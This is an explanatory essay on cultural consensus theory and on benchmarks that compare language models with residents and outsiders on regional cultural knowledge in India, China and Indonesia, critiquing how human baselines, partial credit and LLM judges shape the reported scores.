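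With a third person, we can work out each person's competence. Suppose the product of two people's competences, estimated from their agreement, is 0.72 for Ana and Ben, 0.54 for Ana and Carla, and 0.48 for Ben and Carla. The only competences that fit all three products are 0.9 for Ana, 0.8 for Ben and 0.6 for Carla. A larger group has many more pairs than people, so no set of competences fits every product exactly, and a computer finds the set that comes closest.

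The next step is to work out the answers, giving more competent people more weight. On a true-or-false question, a person's weight is the logarithm of (1 + d) / (1 − d), where d is their competence. Someone with a competence of 0.8 has more than five times the weight of someone with 0.2. If only these two people answer and they disagree, the more competent one has about an 86% chance of being right.

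Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students at a Californian university, who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. The researchers knew the correct answers but left them out of the analysis. The students' estimated competence averaged 0.54, compared with 0.49 when the researchers marked the answers in the ordinary way, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.93. The method recovered the correct answer to 39 of the 40 questions. It failed on whether the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, because most students wrongly thought he was and the method cannot distinguish a widely shared mistake from knowledge.

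Nine people with an average competence of 0.7 are enough to settle at least 95% of true-or-false questions with 99% confidence. If the average is 0.5, it takes 23 people. Researchers could therefore build an answer key for a region from a few knowledgeable residents, provided that the same key applies to all of them.

Sibley, Hruschka and colleagues (2009), in *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh*, asked women in a rural area 234 yes-or-no questions about bleeding after childbirth. A typical pair of people gave the same answer 67% of the time. Under the formula, the product of their competences is 0.34, or about 0.58 each, close to the 0.59 that the full analysis gave for lay women and traditional birth attendants. Agreement was moderate, even though most of these women knew the subject from their own lives.

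Competence here means knowing what the community believes. About four in five of the lay women and traditional attendants said that evil spirits cause excessive bleeding, so agreeing raised a woman's score. None of the 14 professionally trained attendants, who included doctors, nurses and midwives, said this.

### When a group has two answer keys

The method goes most seriously wrong when people have learned different sets of answers. For example, half the people taking a true-or-false test might have perfectly learned one set and half another, with the two sets agreeing on half the questions. Two people from different halves then agree 50% of the time, and with L = 2 the formula gives a product of zero. This implies that at least one of them knows nothing, even though both know everything they were supposed to learn.

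Researchers check whether people share one answer key by looking at the whole table of agreement between pairs. If they do, a single underlying factor, competence, should explain most of the pattern. By the usual rule, the first factor should be at least three times as large as the second, and everyone should have a positive value on it. In Guatemala, 24 women classified 27 diseases as contagious or not, and the first factor explained 69% of the variation while the second explained 8%. Average competence was 0.82. When the question was whether a disease needs hot or cold medicine, the first two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative values. Romney and colleagues concluded that the informants had no coherent set of shared beliefs about hot and cold medicine.

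Mueller and Veinott (2008), in *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, reanalysed the same answers with a method that allows more than one answer key, and found two. The women fell into two groups, which agreed about 13 of the diseases. On the other 14, one group tended to want hot treatments for contagious diseases and cold ones for the rest, while the other tended to believe the opposite. These opposing beliefs cancelled out, which at least partly explains why the women had seemed to lack shared beliefs. Which group a woman belonged to was related to her age and number of children.

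Two cultural models can also have nearly identical answer keys. *When there is more than one answer key* (Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues, 2008) identified two models in Bangladesh, one associated with traditional attendants and one with trained attendants. The trained attendants differed significantly from the lay women on only 20 of the 234 questions, although smaller differences would have been easy to miss with 14 trained attendants and a strict statistical test. An overall agreement figure could easily hide such differences, even where they affect whether a woman gets the right treatment.

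Regional knowledge is likely to have more than one answer key. If a researcher pooled people from all over India, a Chennai resident who said that new parents get bangles and a Delhi resident who said they get jewellery would lower each other's estimated competence, even though both were right about where they live. It is safer to analyse each region separately first and combine regions only if their answers match.

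Newer methods estimate the number of answer keys from the data. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, extended the theory to detect several cultures among people who answer on a continuous scale. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) does not fix the number of cultures in advance, but it assigns each person to exactly one, so it describes poorly someone who grew up in Chennai, works in Delhi and knows what to bring to a new baby in both cities.

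### Models and people in one consensus analysis

*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied consensus theory to models and people together. The people had answered the World Values Survey in ten countries. The researchers call the five countries with low ethnic diversity single-culture (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands) and the other five multi-culture (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States). The study used 146 questions in 12 subject areas. The researchers asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, to answer as someone from each country would. They worded each question six ways, which gave 60 sets of model answers per country.

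Pothugunta and Lalor first pooled the models with the people and estimated everyone's competence on a scale from 0 to 1. In both groups of countries, people had the highest average in five areas: well-being, political participation, migration, social trust and social norms. In other areas, some models came closer to the consensus than the average person. Qwen2.5-VL 72B, for example, had high scores on economic values, ethics and security. They point out that a higher score only means closer agreement with the majority, not better cultural knowledge.

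The scores are also flawed because the calculation dropped the minus sign from negative values on the first factor. In the original method, negative values are a warning that the group may not share a single answer key. Without the minus sign, someone who consistently disagreed with the majority could be scored as highly competent.

The researchers then analysed people and models separately to compare their consensus answers and see which group agreed more internally. The models agreed with each other more than people did in 10 of the 12 areas for multi-culture countries and in 8 of the 12 for single-culture countries. In the table, the agreement gap is the share of variation that the first factor explains among models minus the share it explains among people.

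| Subject area | Consensus answers that match, multi-culture and single-culture | Agreement gap in points, multi-culture and single-culture |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 80% and 88% | +22.8 and +12.1 |
| Religious values | 100% and 80% | +16.7 and +17.6 |
| Science and technology | 36% and 48% | +20.2 and +15.0 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44% and 36% | −3.1 and −30.5 |

On corruption and religion, the models mostly gave the same answers as people, but their answers varied less. On science and technology, they agreed with each other but missed the human consensus on more than half the questions. Agreement among several models would therefore have given a user little reason to trust their answer.

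Some of this agreement comes from the design, because the 60 sets of answers came from only ten models and some of the matching answers were from the same model. Pothugunta and Lalor also analysed each wording separately and found that the subject area mattered more than the wording. This helps, but the models are still not independent, since different developers train on much of the same text. If five residents of Jaurrieta say separately that the Axuri Beltza comes from their town, their agreement is good evidence. Five models that place it in Biscay may all have picked up the same association from the same web pages, yet their agreement would still count as knowledge under consensus theory.

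The study compares whole countries, so it can't show whether models understate the differences between regions of one country. The models it tested are also much less capable than those of late 2026. And many of the questions don't test knowledge. One asks how often the respondent's family has gone without enough food in the past year, and people in Japan or the Netherlands may give the same answer because few of them have gone hungry. Others ask for opinions, such as whether we depend too much on science and not enough on faith, and someone can disagree with most of their compatriots about that without being mistaken about their culture.

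## Models and residents on the same questions

To find out whether a model knows a country better than its people do, researchers would need people from every region to answer items about every region, and models to answer the same items. The results would fill a table with a row for each group of test takers and a column for each region. Here is an invented example with three regions, in which all the numbers are made up:

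| Test taker | Items on region A | Items on region B | Items on region C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents of A | 90% | 45% | 45% | 60% |
| Residents of B | 45% | 90% | 45% | 60% |
| Residents of C | 45% | 45% | 90% | 60% |
| Model | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The model beats the average citizen by 10 points and loses to the locals by 20 points in every region.

Reporting only people's average score for each region can also hide how uneven their knowledge is. Each resident has a 45-point gap between home and elsewhere, but the three groups together average 60% on every region, so they look exactly as even as the model.

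The average citizen's score also depends on how finely researchers divide the country. With n regions, it is

average = (90 + 45 × (n − 1)) / n

This gives 60% for three regions but only 49% for eleven. A model could therefore score higher than the average citizen just because the researchers divided the map into more regions.

No study seems to have asked residents of every region of a country about all the other regions. Studies usually ask residents only about their own. In India, for example, Madhusudan and colleagues recruited people who had spent more than half their lives in a region and began every question with "In your region". The answers describe what people do in each region, but they don't show what someone from the South knows about the North.

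### Chinese regional food

The closest thing to a full table comes from tests of knowledge about Chinese food, in which people answered questions about cuisines other than their own. *FoodieQA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covered 14 regional cuisines. The test takers were eight of the paper's co-authors, all native Chinese speakers working as researchers or studying for PhDs, from six provinces and the city of Chongqing.

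The text part of the test has 705 multiple-choice questions in Chinese, and 295 of them ask which region or cuisine a dish belongs to. The rest cover topics such as flavour, ingredients and cooking methods. The name of one famous Sichuan dish literally means "couple's lung slices", which doesn't tell an outsider that the dish is beef and ox tongue in chilli sauce. For each question, two people who hadn't written it answered without a search engine. If they didn't know the answer, they said so and guessed.

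The eight people answered 56.2% of the questions about Chinese regional food correctly on average. In 2024, Qwen2-7B, an open model small enough to run on a good home computer, scored higher. Li and colleagues suggest that its training data may have included the kind of web pages, such as entries in the online encyclopedia Baidu Baike, that had helped the annotators record the facts about each dish.

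People scored 85.7% on the 307 questions they felt able to answer. Combined with their overall score of 56.2%, this implies a score of about 33% on the other 398. The researchers divided the questions by what people said they knew, not by where they came from, so these are not the scores of residents and outsiders. Someone from Shaanxi who cooks Cantonese food every weekend would count as knowledgeable about Guangdong. Leaving out the questions that people say they can't answer would also raise the score on almost any test. The researchers compared the models with the overall human score, so we can't tell whether Qwen2-7B would have beaten people on the 307 questions.

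More than half of the questions received at least one "I don't know", even though the respondents were educated people working on a project about food. This fits the idea that people's knowledge drops sharply outside the cuisines they grew up with, although it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from region.

The test also has questions about photographs, which local people supplied from their own phones so that no model could have seen them in training. On questions about a single photographed dish, people scored 74.4% and GPT-4o scored 72.7%. On questions that required choosing among four photographs, people scored about 92% and GPT-4o scored 86.4%. One person with no special knowledge of Chinese food tried a sample of both kinds in English and scored 46.5% on the first and 77.2% on the second. Much of the second task evidently depends on looking carefully, so a high score on it is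 weak evidence of regional knowledge.

Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CulturalMenuBench*, ran a newer test that comes closer to comparing regional specialists with outsiders. In its regional task, the test taker sees photographs of a finished dish or of the steps in cooking it, and picks one of four regional cuisines. There are 16 cuisines in all. Five people answered 100 of these items:

| Background | Accuracy |
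|---|---|
| Sichuan and Hunan cuisine | 65% |
| Shandong and north-eastern cuisine | 63% |
| General food critic | 63% |
| Zhejiang and Huaiyang cuisine | 60% |
| Cantonese and Fujian cuisine | 55% |
| Average of the five | 61.2% |
| Majority vote | 69.0% |

Eight models answered the full set of 378 items and scored between 38.1% and 56.1%. Kimi K2.6 and Claude 4.6 scored highest, about 5 points below the average person and 13 below the majority vote. GPT-5 reached 57.1% when the researchers let it reason for longer. People did better than the models at answering from photographs, though the two groups did not answer exactly the same set of items.

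The result changes when models get a dish's name instead of a picture. On the 189 dishes in the task, with words like "Sichuan" removed from the names, Kimi K2.6 scored 67.2%, Qwen3.6-Plus 68.8% and GPT-5 69.8%. All three beat every individual in the table and came close to the majority vote. But the people had seen only photographs. A fair comparison would give them the names too, since a food critic could presumably answer from a name like "couple's lung slices" without a photograph.

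Zeng and colleagues do not report each specialist's score on their own cuisine, so the test can't show whether regional specialists beat a generalist on other cuisines. Overall, the four specialists averaged 60.75% and the generalist got 63%. With 100 dishes, luck alone can move one person's score by almost 10 points either way, so this difference means very little.

The total scores are consistent with either a large home advantage or none. Dishes from Sichuan and Hunan make up about 21% of the 189, and the other specialists' home cuisines make up between 12% and 22%. If the 100 items had the same mix and each specialist scored 90% on their home cuisines, they would have scored between about 47% and 58% on the rest, well below the generalist. If they had no home advantage, they would have scored 55% to 65% on home and other cuisines alike, roughly as well as the generalist. The researchers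 could settle this by sorting the raw answers by cuisine.

A person can also specialise in a cuisine without having lived in the region it comes from. For example, someone can learn to recognise Hunan cooking in a Shanghai restaurant.

The two Chinese tests give different results on which food models know best. In the newer one, models averaged 78.4% on Sichuan dishes and 18.8% on dishes from Anhui, which is below the chance level of 25%. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to appearance, since red chilli oil makes Sichuan food easy to recognise, while Anhui's braised ham and bamboo shoots have no such marker. The Anhui figure is also rather uncertain because the test had only seven Anhui dishes. Li and colleagues found that no model did especially well on Sichuan food when it had to choose among photographs. They had sorted the photographs by cuisine and type of food before writing the questions,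 so chilli oil was probably little help in telling one Sichuan dish from another. How well a model seems to know Sichuan food therefore depends a good deal on the wrong answers offered.

### Eleven Indonesian provinces

IndoCulture, the Indonesian benchmark, covers 12 topics, including food, weddings, funerals, farming, games and family life. Koto, Mahendra and colleagues chose its 22 writers, two per province, from 58 applicants and asked each to write 150 items. The writers were aged 21 to 35, and 19 had a degree. They were hardly typical residents, since knowledge within a community varies greatly with age and schooling.

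The published human score is 100%, and the checking procedure nearly guaranteed it. Each writer answered the items written by the other writer from the same province and could look up anything they were unsure about. The researchers discarded any item the writer still got wrong. This cut the collection from 3,162 items to 2,801, and the editors removed another 372 for poor writing, obvious answers or ambiguity, leaving 2,429.

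The number of discarded items is a better guide to how well residents did. If the first cut consisted only of items the second resident missed, that resident got 2,801 out of 3,162 right, or about 89%. Bad items probably caused some of the misses. But the residents could search for answers, so 89% may be too high an estimate of what they knew without help. Discarding the misses also removed customs that vary within a province, because two people from different towns could give different answers and both be right.

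GPT-4 scored highest of the 27 models in the 2024 study, answering 75.9% of questions correctly when they named the province. Corrected for guessing among three options, that score is about 64%. GPT-4 scored 71.8% when the questions mentioned only Indonesia and 69.1% when they gave no location, so it associated some customs with a particular province. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 73.3%, and Merak, the best of the Indonesian models, scored 53.2%.

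The researchers asked the models to explain their answers to a sample of 200 items. Among explanations for correct answers, they found errors in 34% of GPT-4's and 29% of Llama 3's.

Models did best on Bali and West Java. The researchers suggest this is because people have written a lot about Bali, due to tourism, and about West Java, due to its closeness to Jakarta, the capital. But West Java might have come near the top partly because its items were easier. The writers and editors marked each item as either specific to the province or common elsewhere in Indonesia, and models scored 12 to 13 points lower on the specific items, on average. The share of specific items was lowest in West Java, at 58.0%, and highest in South Sulawesi, at 90.3%.

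We can check this by working out what GPT-4 would have scored if every province had the same mix of items. The table below uses its published scores on both kinds of item and gives each province the overall mix, which is 76% specific:

| Province | Share of specific items | GPT-4, actual mix | GPT-4, same mix | GPT-4, specific items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bali | 76.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 89.4% |
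| West Java | 58.0% | 86.3% | 84.3% | 81.7% |
| Aceh | 70.7% | 79.3% | 78.3% | 73.6% |
| Central Java | 66.7% | 76.1% | 75.2% | 72.9% |
| Papua | 88.1% | 73.5% | 75.8% | 71.3% |
| North Sumatra | 83.8% | 73.5% | 73.6% | 73.2% |
| East Nusa Tenggara | 72.8% | 72.8% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| South Sulawesi | 90.3% | 71.5% | 72.9% | 70.6% |
| East Java | 69.5% | 70.6% | 69.1% | 63.4% |
| West Sumatra | 74.6% | 69.2% | 68.9% | 63.7% |
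| South Borneo | 83.7% | 69.0% | 69.7% | 67.4% |

The mix of items explains only a small part of the ranking. When the mix is accounted for, West Java's lead over South Sulawesi shrinks from about 15 points to 11 and Papua moves up to fourth, but Bali and West Java remain the top two. Across the eleven provinces, the correlation between the share of specific items and GPT-4's score is −0.46, and it weakens to about −0.2 without West Java. Bali has an almost exactly average share of specific items and still ranks first by a clear margin.

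GPT-4, Llama 3 and Merak all had their lowest score on specific items in East Java, which is surprising because it is one of the most populous provinces and is on the same island as the capital. GPT-4 scored 8 points higher on remote Papua. East Java's items are also the longest, averaging 46 words compared with 28 in Aceh, so its two writers may have written harder questions. Most of the differences in the middle of the table are small enough to be due to chance.

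The share of items specific to each province would also affect the missing human scores. About 42% of the items on West Java describe things that are common elsewhere in Indonesia, so someone from Sulawesi could answer many of them from their own experience. Under 10% of the items on South Sulawesi are like this. If people from all eleven provinces took the whole test, outsiders would probably do much better on West Java than on South Sulawesi, even if they knew equally little about what makes each province different.

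GPT-4's accuracy on specific items also varied by topic, from 82.5% on art and 77.3% on food to 63.5% on death and 63.0% on family relationships. Food was the only topic on which it did better on specific items than on general ones. One likely reason for the differences between topics is that regional dishes and dances have names and people write web pages about them, while families rarely write down how their members should treat an uncle. If the same is true in China, tests based on food make models look better informed about regional life than they are.

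Later work has raised the scores. In *Injecting Knowledge from Social Science Journals to Improve Indonesian Cultural Understanding*, Kartiyasa, Cao and Li (2026) tested seven open models built for South-East Asian languages on the full set of items. Without added reference text, the models scored between 54.6% and 75.4%. The best, a 20-billion-parameter version of Sailor2, almost matched GPT-4's earlier result, and it reached 81.4% when the researchers gave it relevant passages from Indonesian Wikipedia and 151 Indonesian social science journals.

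Most of the improvement came from Wikipedia. Adding the journals raised the models' scores by only another 0.3 to 1.5 points, which suggests that widely documented knowledge is enough for many of the items. Sailor2's 81.4% is fairer to compare with the residents' 89%, since both the model and the residents could consult sources. The residents were still ahead, probably by more than 8 points, because the model was not tested on the items that had been too difficult or too flawed for the residents. Kartiyasa and colleagues did not break the scores down by province or test the leading commercial models.

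Permadi, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *No Shortcuts to Culture*, made the test harder by removing the names of the provinces and turning the 1,847 specific items into two-step questions. For example, in a question about which cloth Mrs Gabe buys as a gift in North Sumatra, they replaced the province's name with a description of it as the region where people perform the Tor-tor dance at important ceremonies. They found that even leading models still had substantial gaps.

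A resident of North Sumatra would recognise the dance at once, while an outsider would need to know both the dance and the cloth. This format should widen the gap between locals and outsiders. It also makes wrong answers harder to interpret, because a model may know the cloth but not the dance. The questions are less reliable than the originals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote them, and people who checked a sample of 3,000 found significant errors in 26.2%. An automatic filter removed many bad questions, but going by the human checks, about 22% of those it accepted may still be unsuitable.

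### Whom a human score stands for

A model can score above one human baseline and below another on the same test. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports a human score of 92.4% on 1,696 questions about 45 countries and territories. The researchers recruited five people for each question through an online platform. All five had to hold the relevant nationality and have lived mainly in that country or territory before the age of 18. They could tick several answers or say that they didn't know. The researchers kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer, which removed almost half of the original set of more than 3,000.

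The 92.4% is probably an average of individual scores, because a majority vote would get 100% by definition. If the filter kept only questions to which at least four people in five gave the accepted answer, the average can't fall much below 80%, however little these people know about their country in general. The average would be 92.4% if all five agreed on 62% of the questions and four agreed on the rest. This calculation ignores the fact that some questions have several correct answers, but it shows that the score reflects how the researchers selected the questions as well as what people know.

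OpenAI's o1, the best model, scored 89.6% on the multiple-choice version, about 3 points below the human score of 92.4%. It scored 61.4% on a stricter version, where a model had to judge each of the four options separately and get all of them right. Chiu and colleagues compare both results with the same human score, but the people had seen the four options side by side, which makes it easier to weigh one against another. Part of the 31-point gap on the stricter version may therefore come from the format.

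These comparisons are mostly between whole countries, but the study also, by accident, tested outsiders within one. When the researchers gave questions about Welsh customs to people from the United Kingdom in general, most said they didn't know the answers. The researchers then sent the questions to people living in Wales. If they had relied on the first group, the questions would have been dropped and the benchmark's coverage of Britain would have left out Wales.

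The human scores in the five studies therefore stand for different people and fill different parts of the table:

| Study | Human score | Whose score it is | Cells it fills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madhusudan and colleagues | None | Residents supplied the accepted answers | Residents on their own region, without scores |
| Koto, Mahendra and colleagues | 100% | Two residents who agreed and could look things up | Residents on their own province |
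| Li and colleagues | 56.2% | Eight researchers, including their guesses | Locals and outsiders mixed together |
| Zeng and colleagues | 61.2% or 69.0% | Four cuisine specialists and a food critic, singly or by majority vote | Each person's total over all cuisines |
| Chiu and colleagues | 92.4% | Five people from each country | People on their own country |

A majority vote sounds like the highest standard, and on the Chinese regional cuisine items it was 8 points better than the average individual. But it works badly when most of the voters are outsiders. In the invented example, suppose one person from each region answers an item about region A, their errors are independent, and the group is right only if at least two of them are. The probability is

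0.9 × (1 − 0.55²) + 0.1 × 0.45² ≈ 0.65

The group would get 65%, while the local alone would get 90%, because the two outsiders often outvote the only person who knows. A model that scored 70% would beat this national panel and still be a worse source than the one resident. Cultural consensus theory could give more weight to people who know more, but researchers would have to apply it separately to each region's questions, because different people know most about different regions.

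The right baseline depends on whom the model would replace. A couple from Delhi visiting friends in Chennai who have a new baby might otherwise ask a colleague about local customs, so the model only has to do better than an outsider. If they could call a cousin in Chennai, it has to do better than a resident. A publisher using a model to check a schoolbook on Indonesian customs should compare it with several residents of each province who have time to look things up, and perhaps with an anthropologist. On current evidence, models may well do better than the colleague, at least on food and other things that people write about, but it is much more doubtful that they do better than the cousin.

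Filling the whole table would take careful design more than money. The test's writers should not also take it, and researchers should not drop items just because a resident gets them wrong. People and models should see the same wording and options, and either both or neither should be able to search. Researchers should report a score for every combination of home region and item region.

The workload seems manageable. In the Indian study, each participant answered 611 open questions on 41 forms, which took 20 to 67 minutes each. Twenty items on each of the eleven Indonesian provinces would make 220 per person, or about 5 to 16 hours at that pace, and multiple-choice items should be faster. With five residents from each province, 55 people would produce 100 answers for every cell. The margin of error would be at least 10 points per cell. That is precise enough to detect a difference between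 locals and outsiders as large as the one in the invented example, but not to rank provinces only a few points apart.

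## Even scores that come from generic answers

Madhusudan and colleagues tested eight language models on Indian customs, and the models scored almost the same on all five regions of the country. Probably few Indians could score so evenly. But on average the models got only about one answer in six fully right, and a test taker who gave the same vague answer about every region would also score evenly. To tell whether the models know the regions equally well or give generic answers, we need to look at how the benchmark, INDICA, was built and marked.

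### Five residents in each region

In October and November 2025, five people from each of five regions of India (North, South, East, West and Central) answered 611 open questions about everyday life. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and acknowledge that this may favour English speakers and people who are often online. An answer counted for a region if at least four of its five participants gave it.

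After this step, 515 questions and 1,630 regional answers remained. Residents of the West agreed on 68.7% of the questions, those of Central India on 67.6%, those of the North and the South on 63.3% each, and those of the East on only 53.6%. The East may have more varied customs, or its five residents may have come from more different places, but five people are too few to tell. If 80% of a region's population follows a custom, at least four of five randomly chosen residents will name it only about 74% of the time, so the rule misses some common customs. A custom that 60% follow still passes about a third of the time.

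All five regions had an agreed answer on 132 questions, and on 52 of these (39.4%) the answer was the same in every region. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that everyday knowledge in India is mostly regional. The percentage excludes the other 383 questions because at least one region had no agreed answer to them. An appendix table has slightly different totals, 49 out of 106 (46.2%), which is still less than half.

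The researchers first compared the regions' answers using GPT-4o, and two of them then checked its work. GPT-4o found a shared answer in 87.9% of 2,197 comparisons between two regions. The two researchers removed 634 matches and added 2, which lowered the figure to 59.1%. GPT-4o had therefore made the regions look much more alike than they did to human readers. This may be partly because its instructions were to report agreement if any idea from one region matched any idea from the other.

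The 59.1% is also useful for judging the models, because someone who knew only one region's customs and gave them as the answer for another region would be right more than half the time by this fairly loose standard. A test taker needs no regional knowledge for the 52 questions on which all five regions share an answer. These questions account for 260 of the 1,630 items, or 16%.

### What the eight models scored

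Each question in the first task named a region, as in "In West India, ...", and the model had to answer in one short sentence. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, gave each answer one point if it matched the residents' answer and added nothing significant, half a point if it was partly right, and zero if it was wrong.

The researchers published each model's score with partial credit worth 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 of a point. From these we can work out how many answers fell into each category (rows may not add to exactly 100% because of rounding):

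| Model | Fully correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL | 21% | 61% | 18% | 51.6% |
| Grok-4 Fast | 20% | 66% | 15% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19% | 68% | 14% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 64% | 18% | 50.3% |
| Mistral Large | 16% | 69% | 15% | 50.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 15% | 69% | 16% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14% | 75% | 11% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 75% | 11% | 51.1% |

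The share of fully correct answers ranged from 13.4% to 20.9%. Regions differed by only 3 to 5 points on this measure, with North and Central India slightly ahead. With half credit for partly correct answers, models scored between 49% and 54% in every region. Madhusudan and colleagues think the models have superficial knowledge of every region, and that the even scores don't mean the models represent the regions fairly.

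However, the strict score is a poor guide to how much each model knows. Claude and Gemini had the fewest fully correct answers but also the fewest wrong ones, while Qwen had the most fully correct answers and roughly the most wrong ones. Models seem to have lost full marks mainly by writing too much. When the researchers examined 100 of Claude's partly correct answers, 89 had the right core but added something, 1 left something out, and 10 did both.

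For example, residents of Central India agreed that a ring is the ornament men most commonly wear every day. Qwen answered with a chain, a wristwatch, and sometimes a ring or a thread, which earned half a point. Gemini, which marked the answers, was instructed to deduct half a point for additions, even accurate ones. A true addition could be missing from the accepted answer because only three of the five residents had mentioned it.

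If the 100 answers are typical, about 81% of all Claude's answers contained the core of what residents said. Claude therefore scores either 14% or 81%, depending on whether additions count against it. The higher figure overstates its regional knowledge, because a list of four common ornaments would probably include the right one in most regions of India. The lower figure is hard to interpret without a human baseline. Residents also wrote in their own words, and many of their answers may have included details that their neighbours left out. Gemini did not mark those answers by the same rules, so we don't know whether 14% is far below what a resident would score.

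### Why the scores are so close to 50%

Half credit pulls scores towards the middle. If F is the share of fully correct answers, P the share of partly correct ones and W the share of wrong ones, the three add up to 1 and the score is

score = F + P / 2 = 1/2 + (F − W) / 2

The score is therefore 50% whenever a model has as many fully correct answers as wrong ones, whether it has 5% of each or 45%. The score also halves any difference between regions in F − W.

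A generic answer can earn half a point almost everywhere. On the question about gifts for new parents, a model that answered "jewellery or clothes" for every region would probably get half a point in all five, since bangles are jewellery. If it answered every question this way, it would score 50% in each region, close to what the eight models scored.

Half credit can't fully explain the even scores, because the regions were also close on fully correct answers. That measure can show large differences, as it did between topics. Models got between 20% and 32% of the items on traffic and transport fully right, but only 5% to 13% of those on clothing and ornaments. The gap between the best and worst topics was 17.7 points on fully correct answers and 8.5 points with half credit, about half as large, as the formula predicts.

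Small regional differences could still have gone unnoticed. Each region has about 326 items on average, so a figure of 17% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Even if a model knew all five regions equally well, its best and worst regional results would differ by about 5 points by chance. The observed differences of 3 to 5 points are what we would expect from equal knowledge, but a real gap that size between two regions would be hard to detect.

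Leaving out some questions may also have made the results more even. Of the 2,575 combinations of a question and a region, 945 had no agreed answer, so they couldn't be scored. This removed 239 of the 515 questions for the East and 161 for the West. If models find it harder to answer questions about customs that vary within a region, the benchmark removed more of the difficult material from the East than from anywhere else. This was hard to avoid, but it means the scores cover only the more uniform parts of life in each region.

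### Errors by the judging model

Gemini's marks matched people's 87% to 88% of the time. This sounds good enough for comparing regions, but the overall rate of agreement doesn't tell us how much the judge shrinks a gap. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show that the shrinkage depends on two other figures. Sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that the judge marks as correct, and specificity is the share of other answers that it marks as not correct. They derive the formula for comparing two models, but it also works for two regions if the judge makes errors at the same rate in both:

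measured gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

Suppose that 17% of answers deserve full marks. A judge that gave full marks to half of those answers and to 4.5% of the rest would agree with people 88% of the time, but a true gap of 10 points would look like 4.6 points. A judge that gave full marks to 95% of the deserving answers and to 13.5% of the rest would also agree with people 88% of the time, but the same gap would look like 8.2 points. Even a judge that never gave full marks would agree with people 83% of the time.

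*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that researchers can correct scores for this kind of bias if they know the judge's sensitivity and specificity. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that when two results are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can make the wrong one look better. The Indian regions are nearly tied, so if Gemini were slightly stricter about festivals in the East because their names are less common in its training text, that could create a gap of a few points or hide a real lead for the East.

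### When the question names no region

The second task tests which region's customs a model treats as Indian in general. It has 79 multiple-choice questions, presumably from the 80 on which every region had an agreed answer but the five answers were not all the same. Each question asks about Indian practices without naming a region. The three to five options are the regional answers, without the region names, and the model must pick the most appropriate one. Every option is right in a sense, so the choice shows the model's default region.

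The scoring works in four steps:

1. The model picks an option, and the region it comes from gets one point. If several regions share that answer, they split the point equally. If the gift question were in the test and a model picked clothes, the East and the West would get half a point each.
2. The researchers work out what each region would get if the model picked at random. The gift question has four options, so each would be chosen a quarter of the time. The North, the South and Central India would each expect 0.25 points, and the East and the West 0.125 each.
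3. They ask every question 30 times, which gives about 2,370 choices per model, and add up the observed and expected points.
4. They divide each region's observed total by its expected total. A ratio above 1 means that the model picked the region's answers more often than random choice would.

The table gives the averages for the eight models. The expected shares are approximate, calculated from the published counts and ratios.

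| Region | Expected share | Observed share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 20% | 26.9% | 1.37 |
| North | 20% | 23.7% | 1.21 |
| South | 21% | 18.5% | 0.88 |
| East | 19% | 15.2% | 0.82 |
| West | 21% | 15.0% | 0.73 |

All eight models chose answers from Central India and the North more often than expected. The paper's abstract gives the excess as 30% to 40%, which fits Central India but is too high for the North, where the average was 21%.

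The result is statistically weaker than it looks. Madhusudan and colleagues used a chi-square test, which adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. The total was between 81 and 209, depending on the model, and with five regions anything above about 9.5 is significant at the usual 5% level. But the test treated the 30 runs of each question as independent, and asking a model the same question 30 times is much less informative than asking it 30 different questions.

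In the extreme case, if a model picked the same option in all 30 runs, the repeats would add no information. The correct totals would then be 30 times smaller, between 2.7 and 7.0, and none of the eight models would reach significance. The actual correct totals lie somewhere between these and the published ones, depending on how often the models changed their answers. The agreement between the eight models is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be, since they all answered the same 79 questions and probably learned from much of the same text. The lean towards Central India and the North is probably real, but the published significance levels greatly overstate the evidence for it. A better test would resample whole questions, keeping all the runs of each question together.

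It is also possible that models have no regional preference and just pick whichever answer is most common in India. Suppose the North and Central India share an answer, while the South, the East and the West each have their own. A model that picked the shared answer would give each of the first two regions half a point, four times the expected 0.125. If these two regions shared answers more often than other regions did, picking the most widely shared answer would produce the same pattern as a northern bias.

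The expected shares allow a rough check. A region that often shares its answers has a low expected share because it has to split its points. The East has the lowest expected share of the five regions, so it seems to share its answers at least as often as the North and Central India. Picking the most widely shared answer should then have helped the East too, unless the East mostly shares answers with just one other region and a larger group shares a different answer. Models chose the East less often than expected, which counts against the simplest version of the explanation but doesn't rule it out. Scoring an imaginary test taker who always picks the option that the most regions share could settle the question.

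"Most common" could also mean most common among people rather than among regions. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) found such a pattern among countries that share a language. They asked 32 models 44 questions whose answers depend on the place, such as the emergency phone number, without naming a place. In Spanish, models too often gave answers valid for Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States, and too rarely gave answers valid for Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. A country's over-representation rose with the logarithm of its population (correlation 0.64), though population explained only about 41% of the variation.

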